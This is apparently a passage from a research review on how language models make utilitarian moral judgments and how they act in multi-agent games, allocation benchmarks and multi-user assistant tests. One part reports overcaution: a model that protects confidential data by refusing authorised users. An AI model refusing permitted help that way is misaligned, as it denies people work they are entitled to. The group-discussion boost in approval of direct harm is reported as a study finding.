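| Consequences matter more (C = 0.4) | 82% | **52%** | 42% | 12% |
| Norms matter less (N = 0.2) | 66% | **52%** | 36% | 22% |
| Inaction is less attractive (I = 0.4) | 86% | **51%** | 56% | 21% |

All three changes raise approval of the classic sacrifice by 7 or 8 points, but only the increase in C makes the respondent more responsive to welfare. The other two also make the respondent more likely to act when the action is forbidden and does more harm than good. Researchers can't distinguish these changes using only sacrificial dilemmas.

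### The same model alone and in company

Keshmirian and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3, Google's Gemma 3, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. In the solo condition, a single copy of a model considered each dilemma and rated the harmful act. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, instructed to work towards a shared judgment. In each round, every copy responded to the discussion, reconsidered its position if warranted, and gave a rating. Afterwards, each copy wrote a private argument and gave a final rating. The researchers ran every trial three times.

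They estimated the effect of being in a group on the logit scale, where an effect of β multiplies the odds of a rating above any given level by e^β. Over all six models and all the sacrificial dilemmas, the effect was 0.31, which multiplies the odds by 1.36. If half of a model's solo ratings for some dilemma were above 4, about 58% of its group ratings would be. For personal dilemmas the effect was 0.594, which would raise the same half to 64%. Ratings for impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly. The poster for the final version, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, shows a similar pattern, with effects of 0.635 for personal dilemmas and −0.023 for impersonal ones.

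In the preprint, the boost in personal dilemmas appeared in both pairs (0.712) and triads (0.572). The two did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that a third agent adds to the boost. The table below gives the effect for each model. The last column shows each effect applied to a dilemma on which half of the solo ratings are above some level.

| Model | Group effect | Group ratings above that level |
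|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 84% |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 69% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 64% |

GPT-4.1's effect was significant only in groups of three or more.

Every model's effect is larger than the pooled 0.31, probably in part because the figures by model cover only the personal dilemmas. Pooling also shrinks an effect on this scale when models have different approval rates before discussion. Suppose discussion multiplies the odds of approval by five in two models, one that approves 10% of the time alone and one that approves 90%. Their approval rates rise to 36% and 98%. The average rises from 50% to 67%, which only doubles the odds. The separate figures are therefore a better guide to how much any one model changed.

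These six models came out between September 2024 and April 2025, and their developers have since released much more capable ones. The experiment shows that the boost occurred in models from four developers, but it can't show whether it occurs in current systems or how large it is in them.

### What changed in the models' judgments

The Oxford scale should show whether the groups became more impartial or more willing to do harm. The preprint reports these group effects, with the statistically significant ones in bold.

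| Model | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −0.27 | **3.35** |
| GPT-4.1 | **−1.15** | **1.67** |
| Llama 3.3 | **−5.36** | **1.63** |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.23 | **1.43** |
| Qwen3 | 0.12 | −0.43 |
| QwQ | **−0.77** | **2.61** |

Keshmirian and colleagues write in the preprint that when they pooled the models, impartial beneficence rose significantly in groups. This is very hard to reconcile with their table, where five of the six effects are negative and the only positive one is close to zero. If they accidentally reversed the signs throughout the table, impartial beneficence would have risen, but instrumental harm would have fallen in five models, which would make the boost in personal dilemmas hard to explain.

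Keshmirian and colleagues do not repeat the general claim in the abstract of the published version, where they mention "enhanced impartiality" only as one example of the models' "diverse profiles". On the poster, they describe GPT-4.1 as more impartial and beneficent in groups, although its effect in the preprint's table is −1.15. The finding that groups approve more of direct harm therefore stands, but the finding of a general rise in impartial concern does not. If the table is right as printed, most of the groups became more utilitarian about harming people for the greater good but not about making sacrifices for strangers, and three models became clearly less willing to make such sacrifices.

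When Keshmirian and colleagues pooled the models' responses to the CNI questionnaire, ratings rose significantly only in dilemmas where consequences and norms both favour acting, and that result was barely significant (p = 0.045). They infer that groups became more sensitive to consequences. But approval in these dilemmas also rises when respondents follow norms more closely or have a weaker preference for inaction, so the rise alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

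Their results for single models are even harder to interpret. In the preprint, they count a positive coefficient as a utilitarian shift for GPT-4.1 (0.427) but negative ones as utilitarian shifts for QwQ (−0.363) and Llama 3.3 (−0.868). They also write that Llama 3.3 groups became more favourable to decisions with the worst outcomes, but they report this for dilemmas where, by their own definition, acting has the best outcome. Their descriptions of some models also changed between versions of the paper. They first described GPT-4.1 as a rule-follower that makes exceptions when the benefit is large, and later as an "impartial utilitarian". The models may well have shifted for different reasons, but the labels for individual models are not reliable enough for a designer to act on.

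Another test used 32 dilemmas based on real events, some about killing and others about lesser harms. The group effect was 2.12, and approval rose for both kinds. The boost is therefore less likely to depend on something peculiar to the famous trolley cases, which certainly appear in the models' training text.

### Why human groups shift

In 2022, Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami found that people were more willing to endorse a harmful sacrifice, and less anxious, after discussing it together. One explanation is that sharing responsibility makes the decision less stressful. Other researchers had suggested that groups reason more carefully, or that people are more willing to agree to a sacrifice when they feel connected to a partner.

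Marta Rokosz and colleagues tested the possible causes in 2025 with the CNI model. According to Keshmirian and colleagues, Rokosz's team found that human groups became more sensitive to consequences, while their sensitivity to norms and their reluctance to act stayed about the same. This matches the row in the earlier table where C rises. The result counts against the idea that people in groups simply stop caring about rules, but it doesn't rule out the stress explanation, because people who are less anxious may find it easier to think about consequences.

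Discussion doesn't always lead people towards the greatest total, either. Keshmirian and colleagues cite an experiment by Ayumi Ueshima, Hugo Mercier and Tatsuya Kameda in which groups divided limited resources. After discussion, they favoured less equal distributions that gave the worst-off more. Raising the minimum in this way can conflict with maximising the sum, as in the three-plan example.

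There is little evidence that the models shift for the same reasons as people. In people, utilitarian judgment is connected with a focus on harm, emotional language and abstract language, but none of these explained the models' shift. On the poster, Keshmirian and colleagues report that the groups' arguments moved from negative emotions to neutral ones, and also from expressing disgust to expressing fear. Even if these findings can be reconciled, they describe only the words in the arguments, whereas a psychologist who measures anxiety in a human group also has evidence about the people themselves.

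### Changing who is in the group

The poster shows that whether discussion makes models more utilitarian depends on which models take part. Two copies of the same model had a group effect of 0.29, but pairs of different models had an effect of −0.30, meaning that they approved of harm less than the models did alone. It is not known why pairs of different models show the opposite effect.

Pairs of models of different sizes had an effect of 1.40. Positive numbers elsewhere in the same table mean a boost in utilitarian judgment, but a summary on the website Paper Notes interprets this one as a shift away from it. The poster does not explain the number, so the result can't be used until someone clarifies which way the ratings moved.

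The shift also depended on how agents were told to reason. Keshmirian and colleagues instructed some agents to reason in a utilitarian way and others to reason deontologically, by duties and rules. Pairs of deontological agents became more utilitarian during discussion, by 0.377, while mixed pairs became less utilitarian, by 0.323. If the two agents in a mixed pair had moved equally far toward each other, their average would have stayed the same, so the utilitarian agents must have moved further than their partners.

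Keshmirian and colleagues recommend such built-in dissent to undo the utilitarian boost. It is an easy precaution for a medical assistant that should never suggest poisoning a patient. But a designer who thinks the sacrifice is right in some of these dilemmas will not see lower approval of it as an improvement, and the experiment does not show which ratings were correct.

The researchers also tested whether longer reflection alone could produce the boost, by having a single model repeatedly criticise and revise its own reasoning. According to Paper Notes, it did not, but the poster gives no figure for this test. If the summary is right, something about exchanging arguments with another agent must matter, even when that agent is a copy of the same model.

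### Do the copies simply converge?

Agreement among the agents doesn't by itself change their average rating, so it wouldn't explain a shift in that average. If three copies start with ratings of 2, 4 and 6 and all settle on 4, their average is 4 before and after.

Following the majority can change how often models approve. If each of three copies has a 60% chance of approving and all adopt the majority view, they approve 65% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, they approve only 35% of the time. Following the majority strengthens whatever tendency the model already had. This can't explain a boost in pairs, which have no majority when they disagree. It also fits poorly with the results for deontological pairs, which moved against their starting position.

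Convergence could still produce the boost if approving agents were less likely to change their answer than disapproving ones. Suppose two copies each independently have a 50% chance of approving at the start. Both approve 25% of the time, and they disagree 50% of the time. If the pairs that disagree end up approving two times out of three, the overall approval rate is 25% + 50% × 2/3 = 58%. The rise from 50% to 58% is about the size of the pooled effect, and it doesn't require any agent to become better at weighing consequences.

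Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, found that models differ greatly in how easily they give way, and that this depends on the order in which they speak. They took 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing those that had most divided the forum's readers. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then spent up to four rounds debating who was to blame. The models either answered at the same time and then saw each other's answers, or answered in turn, with later speakers knowing what earlier ones had decided.

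When the models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of debates with Claude and 0.6% of debates with Gemini, while Claude changed its verdict in 28.2% of its debates with GPT-4.1 and Gemini in 41.2%. When GPT-4.1 and Claude took turns, GPT-4.1 agreed immediately in nearly 90% of cases if Claude answered first. Claude agreed immediately in only about 40% if GPT-4.1 answered first, although the two had agreed in 66% of cases when they answered independently.

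Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate inertia from conformity. Inertia is how much a language model's odds of choosing a verdict increase if it chose that verdict in the previous round. Conformity is how much those odds increase for each agent that has already given that verdict in the current round.

| Model | Inertia | Conformity within a round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 times | 9.2 times |
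| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 times | 1.0 times |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |

GPT-4.1 was therefore the least likely of the three to change its verdict under one protocol and the most likely to conform under the other. Speaking order also affected the final verdict. In debates among all three, more than 70% of disputes ended with the person who posted the story cleared of blame when GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

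Prompting the models to value consensus as highly as correctness made them change their verdicts more often but did not make them agree more often. Prompting them to focus on convincing their opponent made both verdict changes and agreement less common.

These experiments test judgments about blame rather than sacrifice, and they mix different models instead of using copies of one model. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran each debate only once, and they acknowledge that newer models have overtaken the ones they tested. Still, both studies tested GPT-4.1, and its utilitarian boost could easily have been larger or smaller if its copies had spoken in a different order.

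Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, studied groups of agents that were copies of the same language model. They broke each of 710 personal disputes and 1,044 news issues into short factual statements and marked the ones that could change a reader's judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial position, yes or no, and the agents then discussed the issue for three rounds. Their positions became much more alike than those of people in real online discussions, and they ended close to the positions the underlying model already tended to take.

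Important facts also disappeared from the discussion. The scores below are for the personal disputes, in groups where every agent could read every other agent's messages. A score of 1 means that the group still mentions every important fact.

| Model | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

The worst result was 0.27, for GPT-4.1 on news issues. Wan and colleagues also found that losing facts harmed the groups' moral judgments, so the agents had not stopped mentioning them merely because everyone already knew them.

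If a group of utilitarian agents loses track of a fact about who will be hurt, its total will be wrong, just as JEREMY's total is wrong when the user forgets Carla. In that case, more agreement among the agents is not evidence of a better calculation. The two newer models lost far fewer facts than GPT-4.1, which also suggests that group behaviour can change a lot between model generations.

The deontological pairs may have become more utilitarian because the agents gradually drifted from their assigned position towards the underlying model's usual judgements. This can't explain the main result in the same way, because those copies had no assigned position and their ratings moved away from the ones the same model gave alone. Convergence probably helps to spread the shift through a group, but something else must determine its direction.

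### Is this utilitarian reasoning?

A model could give poisoning the patient a rating of 6 without comparing the total welfare of the options. An agent that approved of every proposed act would give every sacrifice the highest rating and look perfectly utilitarian on these dilemmas.

The difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas is also hard to explain by saying that groups add up welfare better. Poisoning the patient and pressing the override lead to the same deaths, so better addition should have changed the ratings of both, but the groups changed only their ratings of direct harm. The simplest reading is that discussion weakened a reluctance specific to harming someone directly, though the solo models may already have rated indirect harm about as high as their calculations warranted.

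A low rating doesn't show a lack of utilitarian reasoning either. If patients learned that doctors sometimes poison people, many would avoid hospitals, and some would die as a result. A model that counted these deaths might reject the poisoning because it had considered more of the consequences than a model that approved.

Keshmirian and colleagues also asked people to judge how utilitarian the models' written arguments were, using a sample of about 1%. These judgments had a correlation of 0.58 with the models' own ratings, and so account for about a third of the variation in them. Models that approved of a sacrifice tended to give reasons that readers recognised as utilitarian. The correlation doesn't establish that the reasons produced the ratings, since a model can also write a justification to suit a verdict.

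Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, point out that most tests of moral reasoning measure whether a model's answers match human attitudes. Far fewer measure whether a model can take a principle, identify what matters in a case, and reason to a verdict. The team built a small benchmark for this second ability and tested twelve leading models on it. This ability matters more to a designer who wants a utilitarian agent, because the agent has to apply the principle to cases nobody has rated.

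Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether three fairly small models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) apply moral principles consistently. They had each model answer as a utilitarian, a deontologist or a virtue ethicist, who judges acts by the character they express. The scenarios set truth against consequences, fairness against efficiency, or emotion against detached reasoning. Each model answered three differently worded questions for each scenario and moral theory.

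The researchers then used Gemini and human annotators to translate every answer into modal logic, which extends ordinary logic with symbols for what must be or may be the case and includes deontic logic. Suppose a model answers as a utilitarian and says in one reply that a nurse must lie whenever the truth would do more harm than good. In another, it says that a nurse must never lie to a patient. The translations might be:

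1. harmful truth → O(lie)
2. F(lie)

O means "it is obligatory that" and F means "it is forbidden that". When the truth would be harmful, the two statements make the same lie both obligatory and forbidden. The conflict would be easy to overlook in ordinary prose because each reply sounds reasonable by itself.

Nokhiz and colleagues compared the three answers in pairs and found contradictions in almost none to 78% of pairs, depending on the scenario and the moral theory. The high figure is less extreme than it looks, because a single answer that conflicts with the other two makes two of the three pairs contradictory, or 67%. Some of the conflicts may also come from translating the answers into logic. If a model writes that nurses "should" tell the truth and the translator treats this as a rule without exceptions, the logical version will contain a contradiction that the model might have avoided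 if asked. Since the questions emphasised slightly different tensions, a utilitarian may also sometimes have had good reason to answer them differently.

Even so, a model that contradicts itself on nearly identical cases is not applying one principle to them, and these models had been told explicitly which principle to use. The models in the group experiments were mostly much larger, and they showed the boost without being told to be utilitarian. It is unknown whether they would have been more consistent, because a rating from 1 to 7 contains no premises to compare.

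Varying the numbers would test for utilitarian reasoning more directly than measuring consistency, since a model that always forbids lying is perfectly consistent without being utilitarian. A utilitarian who considers only the lives at stake approves of killing one person to save five and objects to killing five to save one. A group that had become more utilitarian would approve more of the first act and less of the second, while a group that had only become more tolerant of killing would approve more of both.

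## Do language-model agents produce high total welfare when they act?

The models in the last section rated others' acts. People also use language models as agents that download, buy or schedule things for them, and the agents' choices affect what other people get. Agents that each serve their own user can together make everyone worse off. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, mention crawlers that competed to download training data for language models and took some small code-hosting sites offline.

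### Strategies for hundreds of agents

Asking a language model for every move of every agent would be slow and expensive in a large group. Willis and colleagues instead had a model describe each strategy once in words and then translate it into code. The prompt asked for either a collective strategy, using the words "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial", or a selfish one, using four words for self-interest. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 collective and 512 selfish strategies for each of three games, for a total of 9,216. All three are among their developers' small, cheap models, and they ran at a low reasoning setting.

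Each game lasts 20 rounds. In every round, each agent cooperates or defects, then learns how many others cooperated but not which ones. The agents can't communicate.

- In the public goods game, an agent keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and shares them equally among everyone, including those who gave nothing.
- In the collective risk dilemma, contributing also costs one unit, and everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes.
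- In the common pool resource game, agents harvest something like a forest. A defector takes twice as much as a cooperator. If everyone cooperates, half the stock remains and grows back completely, but if everyone defects at the start, nothing is left for the other 19 rounds.

Willis and colleagues add up all agents' payoffs over all rounds and rescale the total so that 0 is the lowest possible in that game and 1 the highest. Their formulas give the following scores for a group of 64 agents that does the same thing in every round.

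| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | **1** | 0.75 | **0.95** |
| Half cooperate | 0.50 | **1** | 0.14 |
| Everyone defects | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

A utilitarian group would therefore act differently in each game. In the public goods game, every member would always contribute. In the collective-risk game, only half the members would contribute, since further contributions achieve nothing. In the forest game, the group would spare the forest for 19 rounds and cut it all down in the last, when there is no later harvest to protect.

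The researchers compared the strategies by running each one against every possible history of a seven-round, four-player game. The table shows how often the strategies cooperated, with the collective instruction first and the selfish one second.

| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% / 8% | 79% / 19% | 51% / 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% / 14% | 70% / 22% | 33% / 12% |
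| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% / 9% | 91% / 24% | 67% / 15% |

The instruction clearly made a difference, but the collective strategies did not simply maximise the sum. In the public goods game, each contribution raises the total by one unit whatever the others do, so a utilitarian has a reason to withhold it only if this will make others contribute later. The most typical of GPT's collective strategies contributes in the first round, and afterwards only if at least half the group contributed in the previous round. If everyone in a group used this strategy, contributions would never restart once they had stopped.

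### How welfare falls as selfish agents join

Willis and colleagues then formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 from each model's strategies, using every possible mix of collective and selfish strategies, and ran 200 games for each mix.

In the public goods game, welfare in groups of Claude or GPT strategies collapsed when only about 40% of the strategies were collective. This fits the strategies just described, which stop contributing when too few others contribute. Groups of mostly selfish GPT strategies had nearly the lowest welfare possible. Gemini's groups still had good total welfare even when every strategy was selfish, because its selfish strategies were much more likely to cooperate before the final round.

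In the collective risk dilemma, welfare was highest when about half the group had the collective instruction. Claude's groups needed about 40% collective strategies to do well, GPT's 45% and Gemini's 50%. With more than that, too many agents contributed, which is the same difficulty Whiff and Poof have when exactly one of them should push.

In the common pool game, group size affected Gemini more than Claude or GPT. Gemini's groups of four did well with any mix of instructions, but even an entirely collective group of 64 reached a welfare of only 0.5. Claude's and GPT's collective groups did well at every size. When the prompt for this game used the word "collective", all three models wrote strategies closer to their selfish ones than to those they wrote for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". A user who asks for a collective agent may therefore get one that depletes the common pool.

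### When users copy whoever earns more

Users can change their agents, and they will probably do so if a neighbour's agent earns more. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each chose one of the three models and one of the two instructions. In each generation, a user's agent played at least four games in randomly formed groups. The user then compared payoffs with one other random user and copied that user's model and instruction with probability

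1 / (1 + e^−(other's payoff − own payoff))

where payoffs run from 0 to 1. Equal payoffs give a 50% chance of copying, and the largest possible advantage raises it to only 73%. A few users also switched at random. After 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs, the results were as follows.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
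| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

In the collective risk dilemma, 23% is about what a group of 64 gets if nobody contributes at all.

Selection has this effect because users copy whatever earned its owner more, and the total plays no part in the comparison. In any round of the public goods game, a defector earns exactly one unit more than a contributor in the same group. Collective strategies can spread only if they often meet each other, which happens by chance in small groups. Suppose half the users have agents that contribute at first and then only while everyone else does, and the other half have agents that never contribute. Their average payoffs over 20 rounds would be:

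| Group size | Conditional contributor | Agent that never contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | **22.6** | 20.8 |
| 64 | 20.0 | **21.0** |

In a group of four, one contributor in eight has three partners who also contribute, and earns 40. In a group of 64, this almost never happens, and the contributors lose a little in the first round, then stop. Their users gradually copy the agents that never contributed, although everyone would have earned 40 if all had kept contributing.

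The incentive to contribute also weakens as the group grows in this game, because the multiplier stays at 2. A contributor gets back 0.5 of each unit it contributes in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. A public good might survive better in a large group if it were worth as much to each person as in a small one.

Playing more games per generation hardly changed the results. Welfare in the groups of 64 was 19%, 26% and 24% with weaker imitation, and 1%, 24% and 8% with stronger imitation. Stronger imitation also produced an exception in the common pool game with groups of four, where welfare was 94% even though 87% of users ended up with Gemini and a selfish instruction. As with the fined defectors in the first section, total welfare can be high even when hardly anyone is trying to increase it.

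Willis and colleagues present these results as the outcomes that imitation leads to, and they make no claim about how quickly real users would reach them. Real users may also stay loyal to a brand or care about more than payoffs. Willis and colleagues gave the agents no reputations and no way to communicate, and they recommend adding features like these wherever many agents share a resource.

Earlier experiments used small groups in which the models chose each move. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim in 2024 to test whether language-model agents use a shared resource sustainably. Other researchers have since repeated it in different languages and added punishment. In 2025, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that reasoning models "become free-riders in public goods games". The newer models' results in the common pool game are more mixed, since a good outcome depended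 on the model, the instruction and the group size. These results also aren't directly comparable with GovSim's, because the strategies were fixed in advance and can fail in situations that their author did not foresee.

### Training a model on the summed payoff

An instruction in a prompt is easy to replace, so a developer may prefer to train the aim into the model. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this with Gemma2-2b-it, a very small open model from Google, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 4 and the other player got 0. The prompt called the two actions "action1" and "action2" and did not name the game, so that the model could not rely on recalling what people write about it.

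The researchers compared several rewards. The selfish reward was the model's own payoff, and the utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. A third reward subtracted 3 points whenever the model defected against an opponent who had cooperated in the previous round, and was otherwise zero. Every reward also subtracted 6 points for any answer other than the two permitted actions. Each model trained for 1,000 episodes, mostly against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies its opponent's last move. The researchers repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

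The model learned to defect under the selfish reward and to cooperate under the utilitarian (summed) reward, and cooperation gave the highest total. When two models trained against each other, the utilitarian ones defected slightly more often. A model trained to be selfish for 500 episodes partly unlearned this in 500 more with the utilitarian reward. The instruction in the prompt was always to get "the highest possible score in points", so the reward evidently outweighed it.

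Tennant and colleagues then tested the models in four other games against an opponent that moved at random. The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time in all of them. The table uses the paper's payoffs to show the average total for each action against an opponent who cooperates half the time.

| Game | Total if the model cooperates | Total if it defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | **5** | 3 |
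| Stag hunt | **5.5** | 2.5 |
| Chicken | **4.5** | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective coordination | 1 | **4** |

In the first three games, a model that always cooperates behaves the same as one that maximises the total, and in the fourth the choice makes no difference. Only the last game separates them, because mutual defection gives each player 4 and mutual cooperation gives each 1. The utilitarian model kept cooperating there and did badly, so it had not learned to maximise the total. Tennant and colleagues suggest that it had learned a bias towards cooperation, since cooperating was always best in the prisoner's dilemma it trained on.

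Saying that the models "cooperate" may be too generous, because their behaviour apparently depended on particular labels and positions in the payoff table. New action names did not change the pattern, but when the researchers swapped the meanings of the original two names, the selfish model seemed moral and the moral ones seemed selfish. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the table had a similar effect. A much larger model might read the table properly, but testing that requires games like defective coordination, where the models' habitual action differs from the one that maximises total payoff.

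Developers can also train agents on examples instead of a reward. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers calculated the best choices in a sequential prisoner's dilemma for a selfish player and for a morally motivated one, then trained GPT-4o to imitate those choices. This method makes the intended utility function explicit, but the training examples contain only the choices that follow from it.

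A model that cooperates with everyone is also easy to exploit, just as the utilitarian learners without language were. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), which places models in social dilemmas with moral stakes, cites findings that ethical constraints encourage cooperation but can make models easier for self-interested partners to exploit.

### One model dividing work among twelve recipients

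A designer can avoid the problems of separate agents by letting one model decide for everybody. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models each assign tasks to 12 smaller language models of very different ability. Each of the 63 test cases contained 50 mathematical problems or questions that require combining several facts. If one of the smaller models failed a task, the assigning model could give it to another, so a case lasted about 100 rounds.

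Receiving a task represented getting work, and fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks per recipient. Efficiency was the number of correct answers divided by their cost, which depended on their length. The final score was fairness multiplied by efficiency. The table compares the best and worst models with simple rules that the researchers also tried.

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
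|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | **0.959** | 38.90 | **36.46** |
| Rule: choose among those with the best returns so far | 0.250 | **122.19** | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Two simple rules beat every model, and random choice beat 15 of the 20. The comparison may be a little unfair, because the models received only the last three turns of history, while the rules used running totals.

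Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian orientation, meaning that they put the group's productivity before equality. This third use of "utilitarian" differs from the moral one. If welfare is measured by the tasks each recipient gets, as in the benchmark, total welfare hardly depends on who gets them, because the number of tasks is nearly fixed. A utilitarian who thought that a first task does a person more good than a tenth would spread the tasks out.

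The models weren't very productive either. The most efficient one, Hunyuan-TurboS, scored 69.46, little more than half the simple rule's score. GPT-5-High was less than half as fair as the equal-turns rule and only slightly more efficient. Strong general models gave up equality for little output, partly because they relied on the ability ratings they received at the start, even when a recipient's results were worse than its rating suggested.

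The allocations were also easy to change. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain its choice in one sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. Threatening models with penalties for inequality, or promising rewards for equality, raised fairness by an average of 0.08 and lowered efficiency by 6 to 7 points. An organisation that wants a particular balance between fairness and efficiency would do better to set it by rule than to rely on a model's default behaviour.

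### One assistant for several users

An assistant that serves several people has to deal with their conflicting wishes. Yang and colleagues, who described this problem as a weighted sum, tested 26 models on three tasks. In the first, users with different levels of authority gave instructions that could conflict. For example, a chief executive wanted to stop developing a product and an engineer wanted to continue. In the second, the assistant had to protect confidential data while answering people entitled to see it. In the third, it had to find a meeting time that suited every required attendee.

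Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% with compatible requests to 86.8% with conflicting ones, and Qwen3.5-397B's fell from 92.4% to 82.0%. GLM-5.3, which had the best average over all the tasks, lost only 3 points.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for protecting confidential data but 60.4 for helping authorised users, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 and 84.1. A model can therefore look very safe because it refuses authorised users, whose loss also counts towards total welfare. Protection also weakened over a long conversation, with Claude Sonnet 5's score falling from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

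Scheduling was the hardest task and the closest to ordinary utilitarian reasoning, since every attendee counted equally. The best model, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in 80.1% of cases. It succeeded more often when people stated all their constraints at once (85.2%) than when it had to ask for some of them (75.0%). Weaker models often chose a time before finding out who was free. These failures come from not gathering enough information and have little to do with moral outlook.

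The benchmark fixes the users' weights in advance, so it does not test how a model would weigh one user's strong wish against two users' mild ones. The requests came from simulated users, and Yang and colleagues found that scheduling success depended partly on which model simulated the users.

### From judgment to conduct

None of the experiments described so far supports linking these results to the utilitarian boost, or expecting groups of models that approve of sacrifices for the many to also act for the many. The groups that showed the boost only rated dilemmas and had nothing to hand out, while the agents who played the public goods game for payoffs were not asked for their moral judgments.

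The utilitarian version of the model in *MoralReason* (2025) reached an alignment score of 0.964 on written dilemmas unlike those it had trained on, a rise of 0.757. It did much better on new cases than Tennant and colleagues' model did in the defective coordination game. But because the *MoralReason* model was judging dilemmas rather than playing games, the comparison doesn't show that training on dilemmas would have produced higher total welfare.

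*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests separately whether a model understands the payoffs and how it acts. An agent can either answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35 or pay a fee to uncover a danger that threatens another agent. In the simplest version, a scripted partner always uses the warning, which makes it worth 1 to the pair, and the agent receives only a share of that. If the fee is 0.10, an agent that uncovers the danger gives up 0.45, the fee plus the forgone reward. This raises the pair's total by 0.55 but leaves an agent with a 30% share 0.15 worse off than if it had answered the question.

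Four leading models always correctly identified which option gave them the higher payoff, and a fifth did so 99.7% of the time, but the models acted very differently. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when helping would slightly lower its own payoff, and always helped when it would slightly raise it. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3% of the cases where helping would lower its payoff, and Fable 5 in 97.9%. The task set the agent's own payoff as its objective, so Sol was following its instructions, while Fable acted almost as a utilitarian would. In some of their explanations, the models acknowledged the loss and said they accepted it for the other agent's safety.

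Fable's generosity did not carry over to the full game, in which both agents were language models and had to find, report and use the warnings themselves. At a fee of 0.15, each agent would have scored 0.50 if they had helped each other and 0.35 if they had answered their own questions. Fable looked for the danger only 5.6% of the time, and its teams never succeeded at any fee, even when looking was free. Opus's teams succeeded 93.3% of the time when looking was free, although the first test alone had suggested that Fable would do best.

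Understanding a payoff is different from endorsing the greater good, so a study of the link would also have to ask the moral question. It could describe a situation to a model, ask whether the costly act is right, and then put the same model in that situation with the same instructions and measure everyone's payoffs. Testing models both alone and after group discussion would show whether a rise in approval changes what the group does. Some of the situations should resemble defective coordination or the collective risk dilemma, where more cooperation can lower the total payoff. Otherwise, a model that approves of helping and always helps would appear utilitarian even if it never compared totals.
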